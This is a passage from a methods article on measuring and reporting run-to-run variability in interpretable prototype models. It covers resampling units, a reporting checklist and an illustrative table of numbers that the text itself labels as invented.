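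At a permitted change of 0.007, certified robustness varied about 500 times as much as accuracy. This ratio overstates the difference because Le and Cao stopped training each digit network when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set, which kept the accuracies close together. The stopping rule does not explain the variation in robustness, and the small number of test images would account for a standard deviation of only about 5 points.

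Certified robustness is not an explanation property, but PIP-Net's global size on NICO showed a weaker form of the same pattern. The spread of each property therefore needs to be measured separately.

Le and Cao also checked whether seeds that scored well on some images scored well on others. They split the 100 images in half and correlated the networks' scores on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for the Mars images. The same check could be applied to consistency scores, where a high correlation would mean that some runs really do have more consistent prototypes, and a low one would mean that much of the spread comes from the choice of test images.

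With such large differences between seeds, the best seed's score does not describe what the method usually produces. Le and Cao object that picking the best seed turns the seed into another hyperparameter. It can be a reasonable way to choose a model for use if the final score comes from new images.

### Resampling runs instead of pairs

Comparing the prototypes of ten runs in pairs gives 45 similarity scores. These scores are not independent because each run contributes to nine of them, so one unusual run can lower all nine.

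In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) applied interpretability tools built for one language model to another, using 11 models and up to 110 ordered pairs. One tool is a direction in a model's internal activity that helps the model pick the correct answer. On the ARC benchmark's science questions, a transferred direction gave on average 16% of the improvement from the receiving model's own direction when the translation between models was based only on general questions.

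When Armstrong and colleagues resampled pairs, they got a 95% interval of 2% to 30%, which suggests a small but real benefit. When they resampled models, the interval was −23% to 46%, which is compatible with no benefit or even harm. Across their experiments, resampling models gave intervals two to three times as wide as resampling pairs, and they used the wider intervals throughout.

An invented example with prototypes shows where the difference comes from. Four runs form six pairs. Any two of runs 1, 2 and 3 match on 60% of their prototypes, but each matches run 4 on only 20%, so the average across pairs is 40%. Treating the six pairs as independent gives a standard error of 8.9 points. The jackknife instead calculates the standard error from how the average changes when one run is left out at a time. The average rises to 60% without run 4 and falls to 33% without any one of the other runs,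 which gives a standard error of 20 points.

For a bootstrap interval, researchers would draw runs with replacement and weight each pair of runs by how often both were drawn. Similarly, a model whose average covers 2,000 prototypes provides only one observation of the training method.

### A reporting list and a sample table

A paper that reports explanation properties should include:

- the claim, and what the runs varied and held fixed
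- the data split, and the rule for choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints
- the number of runs, including any that failed
- the mean, standard deviation and range of every property, with the value from each run in a supplement
- a 95% interval and its unit of resampling
- paired differences for models that share a run or a data split
- the code and thresholds behind each metric
- how far the runs agree on the prototypes themselves

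Apicella and colleagues add that an explanation averaged over several models should show how much those models disagree, for instance by stating how often each feature ranks among the most important. For prototypes, this could mean reporting the share of runs in which a species has a wing prototype.

The following example uses invented numbers and describes a ProtoPNet trained on bird images. The claim concerns the training method on this dataset. A fixed 30% of the images form the test set. Each of ten runs uses its own seed and bootstrap sample of the remaining images. The hyperparameters come from one search that did not use the test images, and every run trains for the same number of epochs. No run failed. Two prototypes match if the correlation between their similarity maps is at least 0.8.

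| Property | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 78.4 | 0.6 | 78.0 to 78.8 | 77.5 to 79.3 |
| Global size, without duplicates | 1,620 | 140 | 1,520 to 1,720 | 1,390 to 1,850 |
| Local size | 310 | 95 | 242 to 378 | 190 to 480 |
| Negative-to-positive ratio | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.13 to 0.31 | 0.06 to 0.45 |
| Consistency score (%) | 27.0 | 2.8 | 25.0 to 29.0 | 22.4 to 31.6 |
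| Prototypes matched between two runs (%) | 41 | 9, between pairs | 33 to 49, resampling runs | 22 to 58 |

The intervals leave out the effects of a new hyperparameter search, other test images and other datasets. Someone who retrained this model once could expect an accuracy between about 77% and 80%, but a local size anywhere from 85 to 535.
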